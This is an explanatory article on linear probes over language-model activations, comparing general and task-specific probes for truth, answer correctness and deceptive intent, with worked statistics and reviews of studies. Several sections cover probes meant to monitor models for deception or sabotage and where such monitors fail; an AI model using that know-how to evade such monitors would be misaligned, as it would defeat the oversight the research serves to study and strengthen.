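# General and task-specific linear probes in language models: why a gap appears and what it shows about shared representations

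## How a general probe is compared with task-specific probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from a language model's internal activations. Researchers use probes to find out what information those activations contain, and some hope to use them to monitor models for false or deceptive output. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) did some of the early work on predicting truth from activations in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, on activations for true and false sentences about five topics and tested it on a sixth.

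A probe that works on one kind of text often does badly on another. One remedy is a general probe, which is trained on data pooled from many tasks. General probes often score somewhat below probes trained for a single task. Researchers disagree about what this gap shows, partly because papers use similar names for different comparisons.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the token's current vector and those of earlier tokens to compute a new vector, adds it to the current one, and passes the sum to the next layer. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the term residual stream for this running total.

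An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer *l* and token position *t*. The open model Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers, and each activation contains 3,584 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 280 activations, and a researcher could train a probe on any of them.

A probe's score can depend heavily on which token's activations it reads. The model processes text from left to right, so an activation can only reflect its own token and the ones before it. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. On TriviaQA trivia questions, their probe for Mistral-7b-instruct scored 0.71 at the last generated token, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.85 at the token that carries the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Other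 researchers average the activations over the whole response. Switching conventions between training and testing can lower performance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a drop when a probe fitted at the last token scores every token and keeps the maximum.

### The probe and its score

The training data for a probe are *N* activations *h*ᵢ, each with a label *y*ᵢ that is +1 if the text has the property and −1 if it does not. The usual linear probe is logistic regression. It has a weight vector *θ*, with one weight for each number in the activation, and a single extra number *b*, the bias. Its score for the activation *h*ᵢ is *s*ᵢ = *θ*ᵀ*h*ᵢ + *b*. Training looks for the *θ* and *b* that minimise a loss, which Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, write as

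$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ln\bigl(1+\exp(-y_i s_i)\bigr)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term penalises the probe's mistakes. A score of +3 gives a loss of about 0.05 if the label is +1 and about 3.05 if the label is −1. The second term penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise fit chance patterns in a small dataset. *λ* sets the strength of this second penalty.

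*θ* is a direction in activation space, and the probe's score for an activation depends only on how far the activation lies along it. Some researchers skip the optimisation and set *θ* to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Neither method changes the language model. If the probe performs well, a simple readout can recover the property from the activations. The online notes *Probes and Validity* point out that this is a weaker claim than saying the model uses the property.

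Most papers measure probes by AUROC (or AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 2.0, 1.1 and 0.4, and three wrong answers 0.7, −0.3 and −1.5. The correct answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

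The bias has no effect on AUROC, because adding a constant to all six scores does not change their order. It does affect accuracy, the share of examples on the correct side of zero. Lowering *b* by 1.5 in the example cuts accuracy from five in six to four in six. A general probe has one bias for all its tasks, so it can rank the examples of some task perfectly and still misclassify many of them. A gap in accuracy is therefore a different quantity from a gap in AUROC.

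An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones. Orgad and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so an AUROC of 0.3 appears as 0.7 in their transfer results. Other papers report the raw AUROC.

### The five comparisons

The scores below are invented. Each column is a task used to test the probes, and none of the test examples were used in training.

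| Training data | Trivia | Biology | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia only | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Biology only | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Arithmetic only | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Both tasks other than the test task | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| All three tasks pooled | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Weighted sum of the other two tasks' probes | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

A task-specific probe is trained on one task and tested on new examples of the same task. The scores for the three task-specific probes, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.92, are on the diagonal of the top three rows. The other six numbers in those rows measure how well each probe transfers to a task it wasn't trained on. For example, the trivia probe scores 0.55 on arithmetic.

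The fourth row shows the scores of three held-out-task probes, each trained with a different task left out. The fifth row shows the scores of the general probe, a single probe trained on labelled examples of all three tasks. The gap is the task-specific score minus the general score on the same task, here 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04.

For the last row, the researcher fills in the arithmetic column by combining the weight vectors of the trivia and biology probes into *θ* = *α*₁*θ*₁ + *α*₂*θ*₂, and fitting only *α*₁, *α*₂ and the bias to labelled arithmetic examples. Unlike the held-out-task probe, this one uses labels from the target task, but it fits only two coefficients and a bias instead of thousands of weights. It tests whether the arithmetic direction lies in the plane spanned by the other two directions. Azizian and colleagues ran this test with six probes at a time in their study of seven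 question-answering datasets, and also tried adding separately trained probes together without fitting any coefficients.

In the invented table, the held-out-task probes score 0.20 lower on average than the task-specific probes, and the general probe scores about 0.03 lower. Either number accurately describes how far a multi-task probe falls short of a task-specific one, but the two are relevant to different questions.

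The general probe tests whether a single direction ranks examples well in all three tasks. Its training data include arithmetic, so they contain the information needed to find such a direction if one exists. The held-out-task probe is a more demanding test because it must find that direction from trivia and biology examples alone. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, many directions may separate those examples about equally well, and training selects one without any arithmetic data. The held-out-task probe can therefore fail on arithmetic even if one direction works for all three tasks.

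A good general probe also does not prove that the tasks share anything. Suppose correct and incorrect trivia answers differ along one axis, and correct and incorrect arithmetic answers differ along a perpendicular one. A probe along the sum of the two axes can rank answers well on both tasks, even though the trivia probe would do no better than chance on arithmetic. The summed probe does lose some accuracy, depending on how much each task's answers vary along the other task's axis.

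These differences are not clear from the published names. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on more than 40 datasets and reported results in three settings. Their "cross-task" probe is a held-out-task probe. Their "cross-domain" probe is also trained on other datasets from the test task. Their "in-domain" probe adds the test dataset's own training examples, which makes it a general probe despite its name. With logistic regression, average accuracy was 69.24% for cross-task, 71.36% for cross-domain and 79.06% for in-domain. Most of the increase comes from adding the test dataset's training examples. None of the three is a task-specific probe, so these results don't measure the gap between general and task-specific probes.

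Papers define "task" differently. Liu and colleagues group similar datasets into one task, so they put TriviaQA and Natural Questions, both sets of factual questions, together as closed-book question answering. Azizian and colleagues count them as two tasks. Training a probe on one of these datasets and testing it on the other is therefore a test on an unseen task only under Azizian and colleagues' definition.

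Researchers also have to choose where to put the probe. Orgad and colleagues chose the best layer and token for each test dataset in their transfer tests. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used one layer for all its main experiments, chosen by how well probes at that layer transferred between tasks. Choosing a single layer this way probably makes general probes look slightly better by comparison, since a task-specific probe might have done better at another layer.

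### Truth, correctness and deceptive intent

Researchers can make these comparisons for any labeled property. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), for example, studies grammaticality rather than truth. Its probes did better within one grammatical phenomenon than across phenomena, by an average of 14.0% at one position in the sentence and 6.64% at another, but they kept most of their success across phenomena. Most of the evidence, however, concerns three properties that are easy to confuse.

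One property a probe can be trained to detect is whether a given statement is true. The researcher supplies the text, for instance "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", and the label depends only on the facts, so the same dataset and labels can be used for every model.

Other probes predict whether the model's own answer is correct. The researcher labels each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, so the labels change from model to model. A probe may also succeed by detecting how hard the question is. Orgad and colleagues' TriviaQA probe already scored 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had produced any answer.

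This difference in the property probed may explain some of the conflicting results in one of the field's main disagreements, which is whether a universal direction exists. Liu and colleagues, who are optimistic about one, mostly made their wrong answers by selecting false options or having another model write them, so they were probing supplied text. Azizian and colleagues, who are pessimistic, probed answers the model had generated itself.

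Deceptive intent is different from factual error, because a model that gives a wrong answer out of ignorance is not lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) therefore compares a model's statements under pressure with the belief it states when asked in other ways. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) removed factual truth from the training signal. They paired the same factual statement with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and trained the probe to tell which instruction the model had received. They also dropped the last five tokens of each statement, so that the text would end at, for example, "The blue whale is the", before the word that determines whether the claim is true.

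Their "universal" probe is the instruction-trained probe with the best average performance on a validation set, not a general probe in the table's sense. It reached a mean AUROC of 0.721 on ten deception datasets, against 0.689 for a standard baseline. Choosing the best of their deception-type probes for each dataset after the fact raised the mean to 0.797. These are all transfer scores, whereas probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The difference between 0.721 and 0.797 therefore measures how much the choice of training instruction matters, not how much performance is lost by pooling. The setting may matter even within deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) treats instructed and unprompted lying as separate cases and tests transfer between them.

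Ying and colleagues provide the clearest sign that results for one property may not hold for another. They told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then labeled true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on this data to detect honesty scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. It ranked them backwards, which would fit if it had learned something about compliance with the instruction, or simply falsehood, rather than literal truth.

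### Rival explanations of the gap

Orgad et al. and Azizian et al. argue that models represent correctness separately for different kinds of task, so a general probe must be a compromise between them. Liu et al. think it likely that a shared direction exists and that probes trained on narrow data miss it because they fit patterns specific to one dataset. Ying et al. argue that general and task-specific directions coexist, in which case a task-specific probe can use both.

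The remaining two explanations attribute the gap to how it is measured. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, argue that a linear probe is too weak because part of the shared signal does not lie along any single direction. They also argue that a task-specific probe can raise its score through shortcuts, such as answer length, that predict the label in only one dataset. If so, part of the gap exists because shortcuts inflate the task-specific probe's score.

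## When pooling tasks must cost a linear probe accuracy

A general probe must score every task along a single direction. If the tasks' best directions differ, that direction is a compromise, and in a simple model we can calculate exactly how much accuracy this compromise loses. The same model shows why a gap of a given size is consistent with more than one account of how a language model represents truth or correctness.

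### The loss from sharing one direction

The model rests on six assumptions about *K* tasks:

- In each task, half the examples are positive and half negative.
- Within each class, activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with the same spread for every class and task.
- All tasks have the same midpoint between their two classes.
- In every task the class averages are *D* standard deviations apart.
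- Any two tasks' directions have the same cosine *c*, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
- Every task supplies equally many examples, and enough of them that chance errors in fitting don't matter.

Because the spread is the same everywhere, a linear change of coordinates called whitening can give the noise a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If we then place the origin at the midpoint, task *k*'s positive examples have mean (*D*/2)*u*ₖ and its negative examples have mean −(*D*/2)*u*ₖ, where *u*ₖ is a unit vector.

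Now take any probe direction *θ*, draw one random positive and one random negative example from task *k*, and subtract the second score from the first. The difference averages *D* *θ*ᵀ*u*ₖ. Each score has variance ‖*θ*‖², so the difference has variance 2‖*θ*‖². The AUROC is the chance that the difference is above zero:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad s=\frac{D\,\theta^\top u_k}{\|\theta\|}$$

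Here Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and the separation *s* is the distance between the class averages along *θ*, measured in standard deviations. The formula is a textbook result. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found that it closely matched the scores of real probes on 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender and general language tasks.

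A task-specific probe does best with *θ* = *u*ₖ, which gives *s* = *D* and, for *D* = 3, an AUROC of 0.983. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows that no classifier can beat this AUROC when two Gaussian classes have the same covariance, so a more complex task-specific probe would do no better in this model.

For the general probe, take the difference between the pooled class averages. It points along *θ* = *u*₁ + … + *u*_K. Logistic regression ends up with the same direction, since the assumptions treat all tasks alike. The product *θ*ᵀ*u*ₖ is 1 + (*K*−1)*c*, because *u*ₖ meets itself once and the other directions *K*−1 times. The squared length ‖*θ*‖² is *K* times that. Dividing gives

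$$s=D\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)c}{K}}$$

With *D* = 3 and seven tasks, the general probe's AUROC is 0.79 at *c* = 0, 0.88 at *c* = 0.2 and 0.95 at *c* = 0.5. No other direction avoids the loss. The separations on the seven tasks add up to *D* times *θ*ᵀ(*u*₁ + … + *u*₇)/‖*θ*‖, which is largest when *θ* points along the sum, so any direction that does better on one task does worse on the others overall.

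The loss grows as the number of tasks *K* increases, because *s* approaches *D*√*c*. At *c* = 0.2, the AUROC falls towards 0.83. The loss also depends heavily on *D*. With *D* = 6 and seven perpendicular tasks, the general probe still reaches 0.95, compared with almost 1 for the task-specific probes. A gap of 0.05 could therefore come from well-separated classes with unrelated directions, or from less separated classes with fairly similar directions.

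*D* is hard to estimate. A task-specific AUROC of 0.92 implies *D* = 2.0 if every example carries the signal, but by Hai and Li's formula for mixed data, it also fits *D* = 3 if a fifth of the examples carry none. Estimates calculated on the training data also tend to be too high when activations have thousands of dimensions. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used the training half of their data and estimated separations above 20 on every dataset, which would leave no visible gap even between perpendicular tasks. Hai and Li correct for this bias by fitting the direction on one part of the data and measuring the separation on another.

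### When a general probe loses nothing

Most of the loss comes from the assumption of equal noise. On arithmetic examples, the trivia part of the general direction adds noise, and when *c* = 0 it adds no signal.

Suppose the seven task directions are perpendicular and each task's activations vary only along its own direction. A general probe that uses the sum of these directions then gives each example the same score as its own task's probe, and it reaches an AUROC of 0.983 on all seven tasks. Yet the tasks share no direction, so the trivia probe gives every arithmetic example the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5.

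For cases between the two extremes, suppose each task has noise variance *v* along every other task's direction and 1 along its own. For perpendicular tasks, the separation becomes *D*/√(1 + (*K*−1)*v*). The table shows the results for *D* = 3 and seven tasks. The last column is the score of one task's probe on another task.

| Noise variance along other tasks' directions | Cosine | Task-specific | General | Transfer |
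|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.983 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.983 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.983 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.983 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.50 |

The third and fourth rows have the same gap, although the tasks' directions overlap considerably in the third row and not at all in the fourth. The second row has a larger gap than the fourth, even though its tasks do share something. So you can't tell from the presence or absence of a gap whether the tasks share a representation. Transfer scores do distinguish these rows, and so would directly measuring how much each task's activations vary along the other tasks' directions.

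Real activations probably fall in between. Ying and colleagues found that their truthfulness data effectively varied in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. When Azizian and colleagues plotted activations from their seven datasets, most tasks formed separate clusters, and the difference between correct and incorrect answers was secondary. Both findings make unequal noise plausible, but neither measures *v*.

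The model also weakens one argument for separate representations. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the plain sum of seven separately trained probes, and that both did slightly worse than the task-specific probes. They take the match between the pooled and summed probes as evidence that the directions are nearly perpendicular, because overlapping directions would interfere destructively when added. In the model, however, the pooled direction equals the sum at every value of *c*, and positive overlap raises the summed probe's score, so the match would be expected whether or not the directions are nearly perpendicular.

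Ying and colleagues' pooled probe, by contrast, performed on par with the best single-domain probes, and they infer from this that domain-general truth directions exist. Their inference is right if "domain-general" means only that one direction ranks examples well in every domain. The case in the last row of the table also meets that definition, and Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be superpositions of domain-specific ones.

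### Negative transfer

Researchers in multi-task learning, who train one system on several tasks at once, met this problem long before anyone probed language models for truth. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) defines negative transfer as doing worse on a target task after training on it together with a source task than after training on the target alone, and positive transfer as doing better.

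One analysis covers a network with a shared part of width *r* and a separate output for each task. If the width is at least the number of tasks, the shared part can hold every task's own solution, and the tasks neither help nor hurt one another. If the width is smaller, the tasks compete. In the simplest example, *k* tasks have perpendicular solutions, each of which a separate model would fit perfectly, and a shared part of width *r* leaves a total squared error of *k* − *r*. With seven tasks and a width of one, the error is 6. A general probe is more constrained still, because it has a width of one and no separate outputs to rescale its score or reverse its sign.

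Adding a source task can hurt a target task even when their solutions point in similar directions. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, the two solutions had a cosine similarity of about 0.96, but the tasks' inputs varied most in different directions. Adding the source task hurt performance on the target until there was a lot of source data. In an experiment on six text classification tasks, sharing a network improved results on four, but accuracy on classifying questions by type fell from 85.7% to 78.7%.

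Pooling can also help when each task has few examples, because the extra data reduce chance errors in the fitted direction. The model above rules this out by assuming plentiful data. In *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) work out when this benefit outweighs the harm in linear regression. Let *μ* measure how far apart the two tasks' true weight vectors are. With 100 features, 300 target examples and noise of standard deviation 0.5, their conditions imply that pooling always helps if *μ* is below 0.25 and always hurts if it is above 0.43. In between, pooling helps only up to a certain amount of source data.

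These exact thresholds require more target examples than features, and probes with thousands of weights are often trained on fewer. Pooling should still be able to help a task with few examples while hurting one with many. Retraining both kinds of probe on increasing numbers of examples per task can test for this. If conflicting directions cause the gap, it should persist or grow as the data increase.

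More data may not remove every difficulty. In *When More Data Doesn't Help*, Hanneke and Xu (2026) consider tasks that share the same best classifier but differ in how informative their data are. They prove that no method given only the datasets can always match one that is also given information about which datasets are most useful, however many examples each dataset contains. However, their proof requires the number of tasks to grow exponentially with the number of examples per task, a condition very far from that of a probing study with seven or even forty datasets.

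### Offsets between tasks

The remaining causes come from relaxing the other assumptions, or from how researchers set up the comparison. Suppose first that two tasks share a direction but have different midpoints. Along that direction, negative and positive examples average 0 and 3 in the first task and 6 and 9 in the second, with noise of standard deviation 1. Separate thresholds of 1.5 and 7.5 would classify 93% of each task's examples correctly. Logistic regression on the pooled scores sets a single threshold at 4.5, which classifies nearly all of the first task as negative and nearly all of the second as positive. Accuracy drops to 53%, although the AUROC within each task is still 0.983.

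One check is to refit only the threshold for each task. If accuracy recovers, the direction was fine. Another is to compare the average within-task AUROC with the AUROC over all examples pooled. In this example, the pooled AUROC is only 0.75 because most of the first task's positives score below the second task's negatives. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), a small neural-network probe had an average AUROC of 0.844 within held-out datasets, but 0.747 on the pooled predictions. Part of that difference may arise because a differently trained probe scored each held-out dataset.

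Threshold problems can be severe in practice. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a probe for regulatory and safety violations from differences of class averages. Its average AUROC was 0.728 on kinds of data left out of training, against 0.849 when they fitted it to each kind separately. A fixed threshold meant to detect 95% of violations gave false-positive rates of 77–94%. For classifiers of malicious prompts, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Using the default of 0.5 lowered F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by 17 points on one dataset and by less than one point on two others.

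With thousands of dimensions, a probe can often tilt away from an offset, but tilting makes it separate the classes less well. If the line between two tasks' midpoints makes an angle of 60° with their shared direction, a probe that ignores the offset completely has its separation reduced from 3 to 2.6, and its AUROC falls to 0.967. Subtracting each task's average activation before pooling avoids this loss, but it requires knowing which task each example comes from and works properly only if the tasks have similar shares of positive examples.

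### Directions of opposite sign

If two tasks' directions are exactly opposite, they cancel when pooled and the general probe performs at chance. If six tasks share a direction and a seventh has the opposite one, the pooled probe scores 0.983 on the six and 0.017 on the seventh. The average is 0.845, and a reader who sees only that number might conclude that all seven tasks differ somewhat. *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (2025) uses source and target weights of opposite sign as a worked example of negative transfer.

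Raw AUROC for each task and each pair of tasks can show whether a probe's direction is reversed between tasks, because a reversal produces values well below 0.5. Orgad and colleagues' transfer scores can't show this because they are defined so that they never fall below 0.5. If flipping the sign for one task restores its score, the tasks share an axis, but their positive labels lie at opposite ends of it.

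A probe's transfer score can reverse even when the model represents truth the same way across tasks. Suppose a model represents both whether an answer is true and whether it is the answer the task calls for. These signals agree when the task is to be honest and oppose each other when the task is to deceive. Suppose also that the truth signal separates true from false answers by 2 standard deviations, and the called-for signal separates them by 4 in a perpendicular direction. A probe trained on honest examples combines both signals and scores 0.999 on those examples, but only 0.03 on deceptive ones, because the called-for signal is stronger and has changed sign. A general probe trained on both kinds of example scores 0.92 on each, because the called-for signal cancels out and the truth signal remains.

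*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar result. Probes trained only on contexts where the model was expected to answer truthfully scored near zero in deceptive contexts, while probes trained on both kinds of context reached 1.000 at the final layer. Pooling helped there because the true answer was also the expected one in every honest example, so training on those examples alone could not separate the two.

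### Task identity as a shortcut

If positive examples are more common in some tasks than in others, the task predicts the label. Suppose 80% of trivia answers and 20% of arithmetic answers are correct. A probe that detected only the task would classify 80% of the pooled examples correctly and have a pooled AUROC of 0.80, even though it could not separate correct from incorrect answers within either task.

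This shortcut inflates a general probe's pooled score, but it may do little harm to how the probe ranks examples within each task. For example, two tasks might share a direction with *D* = 3, while their activations also differ along a perpendicular task axis. Fisher's discriminant is the direction that best separates the pooled classes relative to their spread, and Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found that it closely approximates logistic regression. At worst, it gives the task axis a quarter of the weight of the shared direction, which lowers the within-task AUROC only from 0.983 to 0.980. With a weak signal, *D* = 1, the worst-case drop is from 0.76 to 0.71.

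Two tests can help detect the shortcut. The first compares AUROC within each task with the pooled AUROC, and the second retrains the probe after resampling every task to the same share of positives. Retraining is the more specific test because offsets also make pooled and within-task scores differ. Base rates can also vary between topics in a single dataset, and a task-specific probe can then exploit them too.

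### Unequal dataset sizes

For two perpendicular tasks with *D* = 3 and equal noise, the general probe scores 0.93 on both when each task supplies the same number of examples. If one task supplies nine times as many examples as the other, a difference-of-means probe points along 9*u*₁ + *u*₂ and scores 0.98 on the large task but 0.59 on the small one. Fisher's discriminant accounts for the spread of the pooled data, so it tilts less toward the large task and scores 0.71 on the small one.

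Imbalances of this size are common. The datasets in Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte's truthfulness experiments range from 371 examples to about 4,000, and those in *Latent Undertow* from 25 to 15,000. Retraining with each task weighted equally shows how much of a gap is due to unequal dataset sizes. The way scores are averaged also matters. In the nine-to-one example, the difference-of-means probe averages 0.79 when tasks count equally but 0.94 when they are weighted by their number of examples. But an equally weighted average can depend heavily on chance results in very small datasets.

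### One layer and one regularisation strength

Using the same layer for every task can also create a gap. Suppose trivia has a separation of 3 at layer 15 and 2.4 at layer 20, while arithmetic has 2.4 at layer 15 and 3 at layer 20. A task-specific probe at each task's best layer scores 0.983. Any probe at layer 15 can score at most 0.955 on arithmetic, so arithmetic shows a gap of nearly 0.03 even if the two tasks share a direction at every layer.

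The regularisation strength *λ* in the probe's loss can have a similar effect. A very large *λ* pushes logistic regression towards the difference of class averages, which ignores how noisy each direction is. If the class averages differ by 3 along each of two axes, with noise of standard deviation 1 on the first and 5 on the second, the difference of averages gives an accuracy of 0.80 and the best direction gives 0.985. The best *λ* also depends on the amount of data, so a value tuned on one task may be too large for the pooled set.

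Ying and colleagues tried six strengths and used 10⁻⁴ for their main model. They also found that further training after pretraining moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, but in two Qwen models this appeared only at a strength of 1. This result concerns transfer rather than pooling, but it shows that conclusions about how tasks relate can depend on a setting unrelated to the tasks.

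If retraining the task-specific probes with the general probe's layer and *λ* shrinks the gap, separate tuning accounts for part of it. The general probe could also use more than one layer. For example, *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a detector of sabotage and deception made of six linear probes, fitted separately at depths from 30% to 90% of the model.

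## The view that models represent each task separately

A language model may have no single signal for whether an answer is right. Recalling a capital city and adding up a shopping bill take different computations and fail in different ways. The activations could reflect a failed recall along one direction and an arithmetic error along another, and it isn't obvious why training to predict text would merge the two. If the directions stay separate, a general probe has to average unrelated directions, and training it on more data won't reveal a shared one.

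Orgad and colleagues argue that models solve different kinds of problem with different internal circuits, and likewise encode truthfulness through several mechanisms, each tied to its own notion of truth. Azizian and colleagues go further and call the different geometries of truth "irreconcilable".

An earlier paper, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), found that probes for hallucination did not generalise between tasks, and left two explanations open. Each probe might have fitted quirks of its own dataset, in which case training on many tasks could reveal a common signal, or there might be no common signal. Azizian and colleagues have since made the most detailed case against a common signal.

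### Transfer between seven datasets

Azizian and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of three open models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 Mini, on questions from seven datasets. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA contain short factual questions, BioASQ contains biomedical ones, and SQuAD tests reading comprehension. GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems. For each dataset, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict whether the model's answer was correct. They did this at two layers, the last and one three-quarters of the way through the model, and at two token positions, the token that ends the output and the one before it.

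They then tested every probe on every dataset. Probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA transferred to one another, but most other pairs transferred poorly. The probes' weight vectors also had low cosine similarity, although cosine is a flawed measure of whether two probes detect the same signal.

They also trained sparse probes to see which parts of the activation each probe relied on. Training penalises the absolute sizes of a sparse probe's weights instead of their squares, which pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only some of the activation's numbers. Sparse probes for the three factual datasets shared more than 30% of the numbers they used. Most other pairs shared less than 15%.

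Two probes can read the same signal even if they overlap little. When several numbers carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small differences between datasets can determine which one it keeps. But if that choice were mostly arbitrary, the TriviaQA and SimpleQA probes should also overlap little, and they overlap a good deal. A stricter check would be to train two sparse probes on separate halves of one dataset, which would show how much overlap to expect when the signal is certainly the same.

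The datasets also differ in difficulty, so the gap is harder to attribute to subject matter alone. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) varied task difficulty within fixed domains, including arithmetic, and still found truth probes more fragile than earlier work assumed.

### Combining probes from different tasks

Azizian and colleagues also restricted the probe for each dataset to weighted sums of the other six datasets' probes. This lowered accuracy, so a task's best direction lies at least partly outside the space that the other six probes span.

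A combination of other tasks' probes can score lower than a task's own probe even when the tasks' directions are not orthogonal. The equal-noise model from the previous section shows this with seven tasks and *D* = 3. If every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5, the best combination of six probes scores 0.92 on the seventh task, against 0.983 for that task's own probe. At a cosine of 0.2, the combination scores 0.77. Only a score near 0.5 would indicate that the seventh direction is unrelated to the other six.

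A general probe trained on all seven datasets together came much closer to the task-specific probes, and Azizian and colleagues describe it as falling "slightly short" of them. This small gap, together with the poor transfer, is consistent with the case in the previous section, where the tasks' directions are perpendicular and each task's data has little noise along the other tasks' directions. But the same pattern would appear if the tasks shared a direction that a probe trained on the pooled data found and probes trained on a single dataset missed.

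The plain sum of the seven probes would match the jointly trained probe even if all seven directions were identical, so Azizian and colleagues' argument from that sum doesn't settle whether models represent each task separately. The poor transfer between tasks is much better evidence for their view, because probes with identical directions would rank any task's examples in the same order.

They also tested whether a more flexible probe would transfer better. Their mixture of probes has 16 small neural networks, called experts, and a gating layer that selects experts based on the activation. They trained it on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, the target. It matched a linear probe trained on the same six datasets but did worse than a linear probe trained on the target. This was true even when they chose settings such as the learning rate using scores on the target, so poor tuning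 is unlikely to explain the result.

Azizian and colleagues attribute the failure to the geometry of the tasks rather than the design of the probe. This is reasonable for unseen tasks, but the experiment is less relevant to the gap itself. The gating layer can learn to send trivia to one expert and biomedical questions to another, but it cannot learn where to send arithmetic without any arithmetic examples. A mixture trained on all seven datasets could give each one its own expert and so close the gap without any shared representation.

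Non-linear probes sometimes transfer too. Bhandari and colleagues trained non-linear probes on TriviaQA alone, and these reached an AUROC of 0.68–0.74 on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and 0.57–0.68 on PopQA, another set of factual questions. Both tests are closer to trivia than arithmetic is.

### Setting a threshold for an unseen task

Azizian and colleagues also tested whether a cautious threshold could make a probe safe to use on a new task. Suppose a user wants at most 30% of a model's wrong answers to score above the threshold. Split conformal prediction takes calibration examples kept out of the probe's training data and sets the threshold so that no more than about 30% of the wrong answers among them score above it. The 30% limit then holds on average for new questions, provided they come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. A multi-task variant allows for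 differences between tasks and is more cautious.

The researchers trained probes on six datasets and applied each method to the seventh. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers the probe classified as correct, and recall is the share of correct answers it classified as correct.

| Method | Mean false positive rate | 80th percentile of false positive rate | Mean recall |
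|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Split conformal | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Multi-task conformal | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

With the default threshold, the probe classified 69% or more of the wrong answers as correct in about a fifth of the runs. Split conformal prediction met the 30% target on average but often missed it on individual tasks. The multi-task variant kept the rate low but rejected about three-quarters of the correct answers. Azizian and colleagues attribute these problems to the probe's direction, because when it doesn't fit the new task, correct and wrong answers get similar scores and only an extreme threshold reliably rejects the wrong ones.

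Badly placed thresholds also seem to be part of the problem. On a single task, raising the threshold can only lower the false positive rate and recall. Yet split conformal prediction lowered the average false positive rate while raising average recall. If the underlying probes were much the same, it must have raised the threshold in some runs and lowered it in others. Tasks that share a direction but have different midpoints would cause these threshold errors.

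The probes also do better than chance on unseen tasks. The multi-task variant's recall was more than two and a half times its false positive rate, whereas random guessing would make the two equal. Some of this success may come from training on similar factual datasets. When TriviaQA is the unseen task, for instance, the training data still include Natural Questions and SimpleQA.

### Separate skills rather than separate datasets

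The transfer among those three datasets suggests a milder view, in which models represent correctness separately for each kind of skill. Orgad and colleagues reached this conclusion from ten datasets and four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The datasets include trivia, mathematics, film-review sentiment and Winobias, which tests whether models resolve pronouns by gender stereotype.

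Orgad and colleagues' probes at first seemed to transfer fairly well, with most scores above 0.5, although their metric never falls below 0.5. They also compared the probes with a simpler method that uses only the model's logits, the scores it assigns to possible next tokens. This method measures the model's confidence by the lowest logit among the tokens that carry the answer.

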